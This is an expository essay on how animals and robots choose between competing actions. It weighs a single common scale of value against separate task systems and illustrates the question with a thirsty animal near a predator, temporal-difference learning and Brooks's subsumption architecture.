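# Choosing between competing actions: one common scale of value or separate task systems

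## The problem of competing actions and the two architectures

Action selection is the process of choosing which of several incompatible actions an agent performs at a given moment. The problem arises for anything with several needs and one body, whether an animal, a mobile robot or a simulated creature. It is studied in animal behaviour, robotics, economics, neuroscience and philosophy. Humphrys (1997), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as choice at run time between conflicting goals of different kinds. "Run time" means that the creature chooses while it acts, instead of its designer choosing beforehand. Humphrys contrasted this with solving a single task in isolation, without interruption. A chess program has one goal, however hard to reach, whereas an animal has many, and pursuing one usually sets back another.

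A thirsty animal at the edge of a clearing smells a predator on the wind. It can cross open ground to drink from a pool, eat under thick cover to one side, or stay hidden where it is. Its thirst may be mild or desperate, and the scent may be a minute or a day old. The choice is easy when the thirst is mild and the scent is fresh, because the animal should keep out of the open. Cases between the extremes are harder, and researchers disagree about how an animal with several needs settles on one movement in them.

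### Why one body forces a choice

Two actions conflict when their commands need the same muscles, as when one would move an animal's legs towards a pool and the other away from it. Drinking and listening mostly use different muscles, so the animal can drink with its ears turned towards nearby bushes.

A muscle contracts when the motor nerve cells that reach it fire, and every reflex, habit or plan has to work through those cells. Physiologists call this point of convergence the final common path, Charles Sherrington's term for an idea he set out at length in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). According to King's College London's account of his work, impulses from many receptors reach the muscles through a common motor nerve. Inhibition at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, stops dissimilar reflexes from using that path at the same time.

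*Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors*, a 2022 review, describes an old and simple model of decision-making, now called the race model, in which evidence for each action builds up in its own pathway until one pathway reaches a threshold. The pathways are independent, so nothing prevents two of them from reaching threshold together, or a slower one from overwriting a decision the animal has just made. A thirsty animal might set off for a pool, turn back, and set off again. According to the review, selecting among innate behaviours requires the pathways to interact and converge on a single output.

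Some theorists take the bottleneck as evidence for a shared scale of value. They argue that when many possible commands have to pass through few outlets, it is more likely that a unified representation of value helps determine which of them gets through. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, traces this "final common path" argument to Sherrington and cites a 1975 paper by McFarland and Sibly as an example.

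"More likely" seems about the right strength. The muscles need one command, which could come from a comparison of values or from a rule that fear always shuts off drinking. The bottleneck is a good reason to expect some kind of arbitration, meaning any process that settles a conflict between the parts of an agent, but it does little to narrow down which kind.

### What goes in and what comes out

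In the common-currency architecture, the agent represents the worth of all its competing options on a single scale. Spurrett's blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) quotes the neuroscientists Levy and Glimcher on how this works. The chooser takes the many attributes of an option (its taste, its size, the chooser's metabolic state and so on), puts a value on each, and combines them into one value that it can compare with the value of any other option.

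For example, suppose water is worth 9 to an animal this thirsty, and the risk of crossing open ground near a possible predator subtracts 5, so going to the pool is worth 4. Food is worth 4, minus 1 for the short walk to it, which leaves 3. Staying hidden is worth 2. The animal therefore goes to the pool. If the wind then brings a fresher scent of the predator and the deduction for open ground rises to 7, the pool's value drops to 2 and the animal goes for the food instead, although nothing about the food has changed. The process gives each option one value and then selects a single action, normally the one with the highest value.

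A common scale is attractive because it turns hard choices into easy ones. On the same blog, Spurrett contrasts choosing between a hundred dollars and ten thousand, where more is better, with choosing between an afternoon of tennis and a film. Once tennis and the film each have a value on one scale, the second choice is as simple as the first. He adds that an agent with such a scale need not always take the highest-valued option, and might instead divide its time between the options in proportion to their values.

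The other architecture uses separate task systems, each of which serves one task and proposes actions from its own inputs, sometimes with a strength attached. In the clearing, the drinking system receives signals of thirst and the sight of water, the feeding system receives signals of hunger and the smell of food, and the predator system receives the scent on the wind. If the proposals are compatible, the animal carries out all of them. If they conflict, some form of arbitration decides between them. The simplest form is fixed priority, in which the predator system blocks drinking and feeding whenever it is active, however thirsty the animal is and however faint the scent. The result is again one action, but no quantity inside the animal expresses the value of water in terms of risk.

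In these pure forms, the two architectures would produce very different behavior as thirst grows. The currency animal eventually accepts the risk and drinks. The fixed-priority animal never does, so it dies of thirst beside the pool if the scent never quite fades. Real proposals are rarely this pure. A designer can let thirst raise the level of scent needed to switch on the predator system. Alternatively, each system can produce a signal of graded strength, which researchers call salience, and the strongest signal controls the body. The distinction between the architectures then starts to blur, because signals that compete on strength already share some sort of scale, whether or not it should be called value.

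### Integration and parallelism

Spurrett (2016), in *Common Currencies, Multiple Systems and Risk Cognition*, describes an "enduring tension" between the considerations that favor each architecture. The case for integration is that converting everything into a common currency seems to be the best way, perhaps the only way, to trade off costs and benefits of different types. It is hard to see how an animal could weigh water against danger well if no part of it received information about both. On the other hand, integration is inefficient in some respects, and many theorists are suspicious of general-purpose cognitive systems. Neuroscientists have more recently asked how partly independent habit-based and planning-based systems interact, and Spurrett treats this question as at least partly a special case of the same tension.

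Kaye and Spurrett (2016), in *Robots in casinos*, state the conflict more sharply. One view, common in the cognitive and behavioural sciences, is that an agent must represent the value of all its options on one scale to select actions efficiently. The other view follows Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who argued that machines could be intelligent with no central controller and no internal representations. An agent without representations can't represent values, so the two views look incompatible. Kaye and Spurrett point out that they conflict only if what Brooks and his followers count as "intelligence" includes the ability to select actions efficiently. If their robots never had to choose well between competing goals, both views could be right about different things.

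Kaye and Spurrett argue that the tension is real, and Brooks's own requirements support them. *Important Sources* (2013), a post on Spurrett's blog, points out that Brooks wanted his robots to maintain multiple goals and to change which ones they pursued as circumstances changed. The animal in the clearing faces the same problem, and problems of this kind lead other researchers to posit a common currency.

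The boldest version of the case for integration is that options must have values on a common scale to compete at all. Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, reconstructs the argument for this and concludes that its strong form does not survive criticism. The final common path gives some reason to agree with him, since two reflexes compete for a muscle simply because both would move it, and neither needs a value for that. The more modest claim that options need a common scale to compete *well* remains open.

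### An ordering is less than a scale

"One scale of value" can mean an ordering of the options or, more strongly, a scale with magnitudes, which also represents how far apart they are. Suppose the animal prefers water to food, and food to nothing. The numbers 3, 2 and 0 represent that ordering, and so do 30, 2 and 0, because any numbers in the right order will do.

The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the food under the bushes is certain and has a value of 2, while the pool is dry on half of all days, when the walk brings nothing. If water has a value of 3, the walk to the pool is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 on average, and the animal should eat. If water has a value of 30, the walk is worth 15, and the animal should try the pool. The ordering of water, food and nothing is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the choice. An ordering is also not enough when one option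 has several attributes. The animal has to subtract the danger of the open ground from the benefit of the water, which it cannot do with ranks.

An ordering stays the same under any transformation of the numbers that keeps larger ones larger. The comparisons in the pool example stay the same only under a change of unit and zero point, in which each value *v* becomes *av* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fixed and *a* positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A common currency in the full sense has magnitudes of this kind. Spurrett finds the same idea in ordinary talk of "weighing" options, where two options can be equal or unequal, and the gap between unequal options can be large or small. An animal that only ever faced the same few options, all with certain outcomes, could always choose its favourite using a fixed list of preferences.

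### Currencies in a theory and currencies in an animal

The term "common currency" is ambiguous in another way, which probably causes more confusion. A biologist who says that animals trade food against safety in a common currency may be describing the pattern in their choices or the mechanism that produces those choices. Spurrett adapts a pair of terms from biology to distinguish the two.

An *ultimate* currency is a quantity that a theory can describe an agent's behaviour as maximising, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. For Spurrett, any single ranking will do if the agent's behaviour approximately fits it. Behavioural ecologists use fitness, roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants. Economists use utility, which in the tradition that Paul Samuelson began in 1938 is whatever an agent's choices reveal it to be pursuing. Fitness and utility can differ. For example, laboratory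 animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nutrition, which fits a ranking of what they want but is hard to explain as a contribution to fitness.

A *proximal* currency is a value scale inside the agent that helps cause its choices. Spurrett's stricter conditions for one are that the agent has an integrated set of internal states carrying information about how much its possible actions are worth, and that the processes selecting its actions use that information. A conventional chess program meets these conditions because it assigns values to the positions it can reach and uses those values to pick a move. The scale need not be a stored list. In the blog post on prediction errors, Spurrett doubts that any brain holds such a list, since it would need separate entries for one beer, two beers, three beers and every sip in between. A brain is more likely to work out values as particular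 options come up.

The evidence is limited even for fitness, the ultimate currency. Behavioural ecologists have succeeded in restricted areas such as foraging, where they can use a stand-in for fitness like the net rate of energy intake. Spurrett counts the division of effort between very different needs, such as calories, mates and the avoidance of predators, among the most serious gaps. The animal in the clearing faces this kind of choice. Whether real animals in its position make choices that nearly maximise fitness is an empirical question, and theorists should not assume the answer in order to infer how those animals make decisions.

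### Orderly behaviour without represented values

The number of eggs a bird lays is a standard example of a good trade-off. A bigger clutch means more chicks but less food for each, and better-fed young generally do better. Effort spent on this year's clutch also leaves less for later ones. Drawing on work by the ornithologist David Lack, Spurrett reports substantial evidence that clutch sizes in many species are close to those that would maximise the parents' lifetime reproductive success.

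A bird need not value eggs for its clutch to be about the right size. Natural selection can do the balancing across generations by favouring lineages with such clutches, leaving each bird with only a disposition to lay that many eggs. Spurrett sees little reason to think that rewarding or punishing an individual bird would change its clutch size. If he is right, the pattern has an ultimate currency without a proximal one in the bird.

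A defender of proximal currencies could fairly reply that laying a clutch isn't much like choosing between a pool and a bush, because no two motor commands compete for the same muscle. Spurrett himself observes that a psychologist who defines behaviour by its response to reinforcement would not count clutch size as behaviour. His example of the giant sea slug is a closer comparison. The slug eats almost any animal matter it encounters, including other slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them because it releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. Feeding and reproduction conflict here, and the slug resolves the conflict to its own advantage without comparing anything. That works for a conflict that always takes the same form and has the same right answer. The clearing is harder because the right answer there changes with thirst and scent.

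So the claim that an animal has values inside it because its behaviour is orderly needs more support than it usually gets. The best-known version comes from Shizgal and Conover, who in 1996 discussed rats choosing between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. They held that orderly choice is possible only if the animal represents the utility of every option on one dimension. This is a respectable inference to the best explanation, but it isn't a proof because, as Spurrett says, some other mechanism might also produce orderly choice.

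Inconsistent choices do not rule out a common scale of value either. Behavioural psychologists have found that animals value rewards roughly in inverse proportion to the delay before they arrive. By that rule, a reward of 2 after one minute is worth 2 and a reward of 5 after four minutes is worth 1.25, so the animal takes the small one. If both delays grow by ten minutes, the values become 0.18 and 0.36, and the animal prefers the large one. Economists treat such a reversal as inconsistent, although the animal has applied the same scale throughout.

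Two hypothetical animals stand at the edge of the clearing. One subtracts danger from thirst on a common scale and crosses to the pool when the result is high enough. The other has a predator system that blocks drinking when the scent of a predator is strong enough, and a chemical signal of dehydration raises that threshold. With the right settings, both cross at the same combinations of thirst and scent, so an experimenter could not tell from any record of their visits to the pool which animal has which architecture. The experimenter would have to look inside them or change the problem, perhaps by moving the food into the open. The first animal already places the danger of open ground on its common scale, so it can weigh that danger against hunger straight away. The second adjusts its block for thirst but not for hunger, so it would stay under cover however hungry it became.

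## Converting every option into one scale of value

To weigh thirst against danger on a common scale, an animal must detect its options and estimate the benefits and harms of each every time it chooses. It weights these amounts by its current needs, combines them into one total per option, compares the totals, and then moves.

### From options to totals

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for a possibility that an environment offers a particular creature. Drinking from a pool is an affordance for an animal that can reach it. Spurrett (2018), in *Affording Affordances*, points out that a list of affordances doesn't determine what the creature will do. Even a single affordance doesn't determine when the creature will act on it or for how long. A laboratory pigeon that has learned to peck a key for food doesn't peck continually, because pecking uses energy and time.

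Picking out the options is hard in itself. In *Efficient statistics, common currencies and the problem of reward-harvesting*, Montague and King-Casas (2007) describe efficiency as getting the most return for the least energy. They consider it profoundly difficult to represent the available choices efficiently. The animal in the clearing avoids most of this problem if it has only two options.

Suppose that drinking at the pool would give it 6 units of water at a predation cost of 4, and that foraging under cover would give it 3 units of food at no cost. These are amounts of different things, so the animal can't compare them yet. It needs a weight for each, which is the value that one unit has for it at the moment:

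value = (water weight × water) + (food weight × food) − (danger weight × danger)

The weights on food and danger can stay at 1 while the weight on water rises with thirst.

| Situation | Value of drinking | Value of foraging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild thirst (water weight 1), predation cost 4 | 1 × 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 | Forage |
| Strong thirst (water weight 2), predation cost 4 | 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 | 3 | Drink |
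| Strong thirst (water weight 2), predation cost 10 | 2 × 6 − 10 = 2 | 3 | Forage |

A change in either thirst or danger can switch the animal between drinking at the pool and foraging. With a predation penalty of *c*, drinking beats foraging whenever 6*w* − *c* is more than 3, so the water weight *w* has to exceed (3 + *c*)/6. This threshold is about 1.17 when the penalty is 4 and about 2.17 when it is 10. An animal with a water weight of 3 would cross the open ground even at the higher penalty. However great the danger, a thirsty enough animal would accept it.

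A real animal would struggle to estimate the value of every option. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, notes that the estimates would have to cover the energy, water, salt and time an action may use, any exposure to predators, and whatever the animal could have gained by doing something else. The benefits are just as varied, and all of them are uncertain to some degree.

The animal also cannot measure its own needs directly. Salt receptors respond partly to the sodium already in the body, so their signals are ambiguous. Sweeteners without calories activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. To sense temperature, the brain has to combine signals from receptors that are very unevenly spread. On the human face, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The weights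 are therefore estimates too, and an animal that does the sum correctly can still choose badly if it has misjudged its thirst.

Multiplying and adding is only the simplest version of the calculation. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) allows for value that doesn't rise in proportion to quantity, so each extra unit of a good may be worth less than the one before. If the first 3 units of water are worth 2 each to the thirsty animal and the next 3 only 1 each, the drink is worth 9 instead of 12. The animal would then stay under cover if the risk of predation subtracted more than 6, instead of more than 9 as before. Some needs also have a set point, such as the level of hydration an animal values most, and drinking beyond it would lower the total.

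Once each option has a total, the animal can take the one with the highest. Spurrett needs only the weaker claim that the animal does the better thing more often than it otherwise would. The command to act still has to pass through the final common path, where the nervous system already blocks incompatible movements. He suggests that this is a natural place for values to take effect, because the circuits that rule out impossible combinations could also let the remaining candidates compete.

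### How experience could supply the values

Natural selection could set some of these values in advance. An animal has to learn others, and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, describes how it might do so. In Sripada's account of the value-based methods, the agent starts with a reward function, which gives a weight to each thing that matters to it, such as nourishment and safety. From experience it learns the expected value of its actions, which is the total future reward it can expect from them. That total combines nourishment and safety in one weighted sum, so the learned values are also in one currency.

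A standard method of this kind is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate of how good its previous situation was:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *s* is the situation the agent has just left, and V(s) is its estimate of the total future reward from there. The agent received reward *r* on this step and is now in situation *s′*, which it estimates at V(s′). The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later reward. The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of *s*, usually a better one because it includes a step of real experience. Subtracting the old estimate gives the prediction error, which is positive when things turned out better than the agent expected. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error that the agent adds to its old estimate. The arrow means that the result replaces the old V(s).

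Suppose the very thirsty animal makes the trip to the pool in two steps. Crossing the open ground brings a reward of −4, and drinking brings 2 × 6 = 12. Both estimates start at 0, α is ½, and γ is 1, so later reward counts in full. On the first trip, the crossing produces an error of −4 + 0 − 0 = −4, and the estimate for setting out falls to −2. Drinking produces an error of 12, so the estimate for being at the pool rises to 6. On the second trip, the animal now values the pool at 6, so the crossing produces an error of −4 + 6 − (−2) = 4, and the estimate for setting out rises to 0.

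| Trips completed | Estimate for setting out | Estimate for being at the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 11.25 |
| Very many | close to 8 | close to 12 |

The estimate for setting out approaches 8, the value of drinking in the weighted sum. The animal doesn't need to compute the whole sum, because the value of the water spreads back gradually from the pool to the edge of the clearing over repeated trips.

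But an animal that always took the highest-valued option would never have learned to prefer the pool. If it already knows that foraging is worth 3, the pool looks worse than the bushes until it has made four trips there. So it needs to sometimes try options that look worse.

The reward of −4 is a little odd too. An animal that a predator catches learns nothing from the experience, so the penalty for crossing must come from something survivable, such as a fright, or from an inherited aversion to open ground. Spurrett allows for an extreme case in which natural selection sets all the values and the animal learns nothing, though he doesn't know whether any real species is like this. He also argues that an animal can't learn from reward unless it has signals for expected and actual reward that it can compare. Policy-gradient methods, which use reward to adjust an agent's tendencies to act without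 storing a value for each action, may be an exception.

In a problem like the clearing, learned values can also become wrong when the animal's needs change. The 8 is what the pool is worth to a very thirsty animal. If its thirst subsides and the water weight drops to 1, the right value is 2, but the stored value is still 8, so the animal would go into the open for a drink it hardly needs. The animal could treat its level of thirst as part of the situation and learn a separate value for each level, but this would take many more trips. Or it could learn to predict water and danger separately, with the same update for each, and apply the weights only when it chooses. It could then respond to a change in thirst at once, but it would have to weight and add the predictions again for every choice.

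### What the scale might measure

The arithmetic is the same whatever the common unit is, but proposals differ a lot about what the unit measures in a real animal.

In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) noted that physiologists studying how animals regulate their temperature, food and fluids had no way to compare the strength of one drive with that of another. An animal that is both cold and hungry still has to rank its needs, and Cabanac proposed that it ranks them by pleasure.

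Pleasure is attractive as a common scale because it already seems to vary with need. Water, for example, is more pleasant after a long walk. Measuring pleasure is a problem, however. Cabanac used choice behaviour as one measure, but if it were the only measure, animals would by definition choose what pleases them most. With people, an experimenter can avoid this circularity by asking them to rate their pleasure and comparing the ratings with their choices.

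Spurrett gives a more direct reason for doubt, which is that people willingly do things that involve a lot of pain, such as climbing mountains. Most brain scientists who study reward now distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and think that only wanting could make behaviour consistent with a single scale of value. Some researchers on pain and pleasure still defend the hedonic view. Sripada avoids the dispute by defining value through its role in decisions and leaving open how it relates to pleasure.

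Reward is another candidate, but the word can refer to two quantities that a theory of choice has to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, reward is what the agent receives on a single step, and value is the total reward it expects to follow. Only value can serve as the common scale, because the first step towards the pool brings a reward of −4, and an animal that compared immediate rewards would never set out, however thirsty it was.

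Expected utility also weights each outcome by its probability, as in the earlier example of a pool that is often dry. If the pool is dry one day in three, the very thirsty animal can expect ⅔ × 12 − 4 = 4 from the trip, which is still better than foraging. If the pool is dry every other day, it can expect only 2 and should stay under cover. Spurrett thinks the currency has to be this abstract because no concrete quantity is always in short supply. Biologists often use calories in models of foraging, but an animal might be short of water or time instead, and if it valued everything in calories, it would give water a value of zero. Similarly, he notes that people who aren't poor are more likely to run short of time than of money when they buy groceries.

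Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, model decisions in which goals can change in value or availability over time. Recent studies suggest that the brain prepares action plans for several goals at once and uses incoming information to bias the competition between them until the agent pursues a single goal. This competition has to combine each goal's changing value with the effort of reaching it. Their model puts both on one scale, the probability that a plan will bring the highest reward with the least effort.

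Probabilities have no units, so they are convenient for comparing unlike quantities, but they leave out how much each option is worth. If the animal is certain that the pool is better than the bushes, the probability that the pool is best is 1, whether the pool is worth 4 or 400. The animal can use that probability to choose between the two, but not to judge how much extra danger the pool would justify.

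Spurrett thinks these proposals compete when researchers offer them as accounts of what happens inside an animal. If an animal went to the pool both because that option had the most expected utility and because it was the most pleasant, its choice would have more causes than it needed. The problem would disappear if expected utility and pleasantness were the same internal state under different names, but he thinks this is unlikely and concludes that at most one of the current proposals can be correct.

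These accounts could all be wrong if, as Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, no universal scale of value exists. In their view, people can compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. An animal might compare the pool and the bushes as ways of getting through the afternoon, yet have no scale that also ranks them against finding a mate. The table for the clearing doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only two options and a full common currency would have to include finding a mate as well.

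### Whether orderly choice requires a common scale

Many supporters of a common currency think that an animal could not choose well without one. Spurrett compares two widely cited claims that a common currency is needed and shows that they concern different currencies. The behavioural ecologists McNamara and Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone trying to understand behaviour through its evolutionary advantages has to find a common currency for costs and benefits. Their currency is fitness, an ultimate currency that the biologist needs but the animal need never calculate. Shizgal and Conover's claim about orderly choice concerns a proximal currency inside the rat, so McNamara and Houston's claim could be true without supporting it.

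Shizgal and Conover's claim therefore rests on their argument alone. A rat's possible rewards differ in kind as well as in amount, but its choices still respond to the size of the reward it gives up, and it values a combination of two rewards at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover argue that the rat can do this only by placing different kinds of reward on a single dimension, so it must have such a dimension inside it.

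The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an animal must convert its options into one scale of value. In the clearing example, thirst and danger each have two levels, so there are four combinations. The weighted sum favours drinking only when thirst is strong and danger is low. An animal that followed the rule "drink when very thirsty and the scent is faint, otherwise forage" would make the right choice in all four cases without assigning a value to water, food or danger. Spurrett notes that artificial agents can work in a similar way, since a policy, which maps situations to actions, can be a lookup table.

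The strong form of the argument, which Spurrett rejected in 2009, also holds that an orderly comparison can end in a choice only if the options have values on a common scale. The lookup table is a counterexample, at least if "orderly" describes the resulting choices. Spurrett thought the argument's failure had consequences well beyond animal behaviour, and took it as a reason to re-examine the sense in which complex living systems, including people, are straightforwardly agents. The worry is presumably that if no single scale covers all of a person's options, she may have no single set of preferences for her actions to serve.

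A defender can reply that the lookup table works only because the problem is small. If thirst, hunger, danger, the amount of water and the amount of food can each take ten levels, the table needs 100,000 (10⁵) entries. The weighted sum needs only a weight for each good and an estimate for each option. If the food in the bushes turns out to be less nourishing than the animal thought, the animal can correct one estimate instead of revising a large share of the table's entries.

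Several theorists have made versions of what Sripada calls the "How else?" argument. Its main idea is that value is an efficient way to record trade-offs between unlike goods and to adjust them through experience. Without value, Sripada says, recording the trade-offs between even two goods becomes prohibitively complex.

"Prohibitively" may be too strong for a choice between two goods. An animal that only ever chose between the pool and the bushes could drink whenever its thirst exceeded a threshold that rose with danger. This rule is compact and assigns no value to either option. But if the animal needs one such rule for every pair of options, 10 options require 45 rules, compared with only 10 values on a common scale. The "How else?" argument therefore has little force for an animal with few options, and gets stronger as the options multiply and vary in more ways.

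The argument also supports a more modest conclusion than Shizgal and Conover's. It gives a reason to expect value representations, but Sripada accepts that this expectation could be wrong. He lists other ways to choose, including rules that link a condition directly to an action, habits that repeat whatever the agent has done most often, and rankings without magnitudes. He says that if strong evidence showed that one of these governed some area of behaviour, the common-currency view would be false there.

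### When a scale of value is worth its cost

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett argues that preferences can make action selection more efficient, but gives up the stronger claim that they must. He uses "preferences" for internal states that represent the expected value of actions in a given situation. The animal need not be conscious of these states or reason with them. Its action selection is more efficient the more fully it achieves its goals and the fewer resources it uses to do so.

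Spurrett adapts the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. Spurrett adds the complexity of the body, which has many needs and many muscles to coordinate. When needs, opportunities and dangers all vary, doing the right thing at the right time involves difficult trade-offs. An animal can choose better by using values that respond to all three.

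He says natural selection will favour preferences only under certain conditions. The parts of the body in question must have more than one use. A car's airbag has only one, so a sensor can trigger it directly, without comparing options. The situation must also be one where simple cues don't reliably indicate the best response. Finally, the benefits of having preferences must outweigh the disadvantages, and the species must be able to evolve the necessary mechanisms.

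Brooks would object that an agent can use the world itself as its best model. Spurrett's answer seems right about values. An animal can look at a pool of water again instead of remembering it, but it can't learn by looking how much a drink is worth to it now.

He also doubts that preferences would create a bottleneck. They are much sparser than a detailed model of the world, and an animal could carry them as an extra signal in circuits that already control its movements.

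The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a different reason for thinking most animals can do without preferences. The parts of an animal's body all benefit from its survival, so its internal signals of need should be honest and reliable, and a fixed ranking of drives should be enough. Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to interpret, as with salt and temperature, and that a fixed ranking rules out useful trade-offs. He also suspects that part of the disagreement is verbal, because a drive whose strength reflects both the animal's need and the available opportunity already functions as a preference.

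Animals may simplify the problem by switching between modes, such as foraging and defending a territory, but they still have to make choices within each mode. Brooding herring gulls, for example, prefer some eggs to others, depending on features such as size, shape and colour. Animals also have to decide when to switch modes, which again involves possible gains and losses.

The clearing example shows roughly when comparing values is worthwhile. If the three situations in the first table are equally common, an animal that compares values gets 3, 8 and 3, an average of about 4.67. One that drinks whenever it is very thirsty gets 3, 8 and 2, an average of about 4.33. The full comparison gains only a third of a unit per choice, so the crude rule is better if the energy and delay of estimating danger and doing the sum outweigh that gain. But if high predation risk subtracted 40 instead of 10,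 the crude rule would bring 12 − 40 = −28 in the third situation, and the comparison would be well worth the energy and delay. This fits Spurrett's condition that the environment must vary in ways that matter to the animal.

Precision also requires signaling capacity. Nervous systems have a limited amount, so they compress quantities and encode them relative to a shifting baseline. A cell that could signal only ten levels of value could separate the bushes at 3 from the pool at 8 if its range ran from 0 to 10. If the range ran from 0 to 100, each level would span ten units, and both options would fall in the lowest one.

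Spurrett expects animals to economise in other ways too. They may choose between broad categories, such as foraging and resting, before they compare particular actions. Some urgent behaviour, such as a dependent infant's first movements to feed, may bypass comparison. Different parts of the brain may also keep their own simplified copies of the animal's preferences, which saves time but means the copies can conflict. He gives the example of an abstinent addict whose attention still turns towards signs of the drug.

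The likely result is a mix of precise and crude comparisons. An omnivore might rank foods in fine detail but use a much cruder process to switch between foraging and other activities. This is a substantial concession for the common-currency view, because the case for a common currency is strongest where needs differ in kind, as with water and safety, and the animal would compare those needs most crudely.

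### Spurrett and Dennett on competition and currency

*Affording Affordances* responded to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which describes brains as control centres for dealing with affordances. Spurrett found the book "a little cryptic" about how a creature selects among them, and he proposed preferences as a good general solution. He also argued that any creature that learns by reinforcement must already have preferences, since it must register whether an action's result was better or worse than some reference, such as the expected reward. Preferences would then be an example of what Dennett calls competence without comprehension, because the creature benefits from them without understanding them.

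In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) accepted most of this. He agreed that a creature gains nothing from tracking many affordances unless it has some way to prioritise them, and that inborn and acquired preferences could provide one. He also endorsed the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's model, recommended by Spurrett, in which the brain specifies several possible actions in parallel while they compete.

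Dennett was more guarded about whether the brain needs a common currency to represent all preferences, saying it depends on what the terms mean. He thought a brain definitely needs a functional bottleneck, probably not in any one place, where the right candidates can really compete. He preferred not to argue about whether that competition counts as representation. Spurrett can accept this, since he is willing to replace "representation" with "tracking" as long as something does the tracking. But a bottleneck doesn't require a common currency, because candidates could compete there on signals whose strength is a poor guide to each action's value.

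Dennett also took the metaphor of currency more literally than most people do. He asked what neurons buy with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, if it is the currency of reward. Perhaps they use it to grow more branches, which would bring them more connections, more influence and so more security. In the weighted sum, value is only a unit of measurement, so an option worth 8 beats an option worth 3 without anything being spent.

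His question still points to an assumption in the arithmetic, that the signals already stand for value. A programmer can declare that a counter in a video game stands for utility, but no one can do that for a brain, so some physical process has to give the signals their role. Dennett suggested that a real economy among neurons might do it. Temporal-difference learning offers a less literal possibility, in which a signal comes to stand for the value of the pool because errors keep correcting it towards the reward the animal finds there.

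## Task systems that override one another without comparing values

The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* doesn't eat its own eggs because its egg-laying hormone suppresses feeding. Spurrett, who takes the case from Davis and colleagues (1977), stresses that the slug doesn't represent its eggs as having a low or negative value. It presumably doesn't even need to recognise them, since the hormone acts on feeding in general. If so, the slug would also pass up other good food while laying.

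Control of this kind links detection directly to action and resolves conflicts between links by a rule that doesn't require the agent to hold a value for anything. The rule may be chemical inhibition, as in the slug, a fixed priority, or switching between modes in which only some of the links work.

### How Brooks's layers override each other

In the early 1980s most roboticists divided a robot's control system into a part that built a model of the world from sensor data, a part that made a plan and a part that carried it out. Gat recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning was so slow that the world could change before the plan was ready. One unexpected result could also leave the robot carrying out the rest of its plan in the wrong circumstances, with researchers chasing it to press the emergency stop.

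Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the control system by task. He listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders without hitting things, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At higher levels it builds maps, recognizes objects and plans changes to the world. Brooks proposed to build and debug the layer for level 0, then leave it unaltered and add the layer for level 1 on top. He called this a subsumption architecture because each new layer can subsume, or take over, the roles of those below.

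A layer is a network of small modules that send one another messages over wires. Each module has a few possible states and a little memory, and the modules share no common store of information. Modules don't confirm receipt of messages, and a new message can replace an old one before the receiving module has read it. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a module, replacing it with its own, or inhibit a module's output by blocking it. In both cases the higher layer prevails because of where the designer attached the wire, and the robot doesn't compare the importance of the two messages.

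The first three layers show how this works in practice:

- Level 0 uses sonar. It treats every point that the sonar detects as the source of a repulsive force, which weakens with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushes four times as hard as a chair two metres away. The robot moves away if the combined force is strong enough, and it halts if something is directly ahead.
- Level 1 picks a new heading at random every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid treats this heading as a force too, adds it to the repulsive forces from the sonar, and steers in the resulting direction. Its command suppresses the one from level 0.
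- Level 2 uses cameras to look for a distant place to go. It inhibits wandering while it looks, so that the robot stays put, and then sends Avoid a heading towards the chosen place, which suppresses the random one. Avoid still steers the robot around any chairs on the way.

This arrangement is robust. If level 2 fails to produce a heading in time, nothing suppresses the random heading, and the robot goes back to wandering safely.

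The Avoid module makes this robot a slightly imperfect example of control without a common scale. It adds a tendency to travel to a tendency to keep clear of furniture, and acts on the total. This is similar to subtracting the danger of open ground from the benefit of a drink, although the forces only determine a direction of movement and don't represent how bad a collision would be. The robot doesn't add tendencies together like this between its layers.

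Brooks illustrated how the importance of goals can change with a robot that inspects railway tracks. When it hears a train, getting out of the way becomes much more important than checking the last ten ties. In a subsumption architecture, each layer can pursue its own goal at the same time, and suppression determines which commands reach the motors, so the robot doesn't have to commit early to one goal. But the designer has to foresee the train and wire in a response. This is easy if the robot should always get off the track, but harder if the right response depends on how far away the train is and how much the inspection matters.

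### Why Brooks denied the need for representation

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks wrote that only someone observing his robots "imputes a central representation or central control". He described the robot itself as a collection of competing behaviours. Each layer connects perception directly to action, and a coherent pattern emerges from the layers' interactions. The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) quotes this passage and compares it with Dennett's theory that consciousness has no central place where everything comes together.

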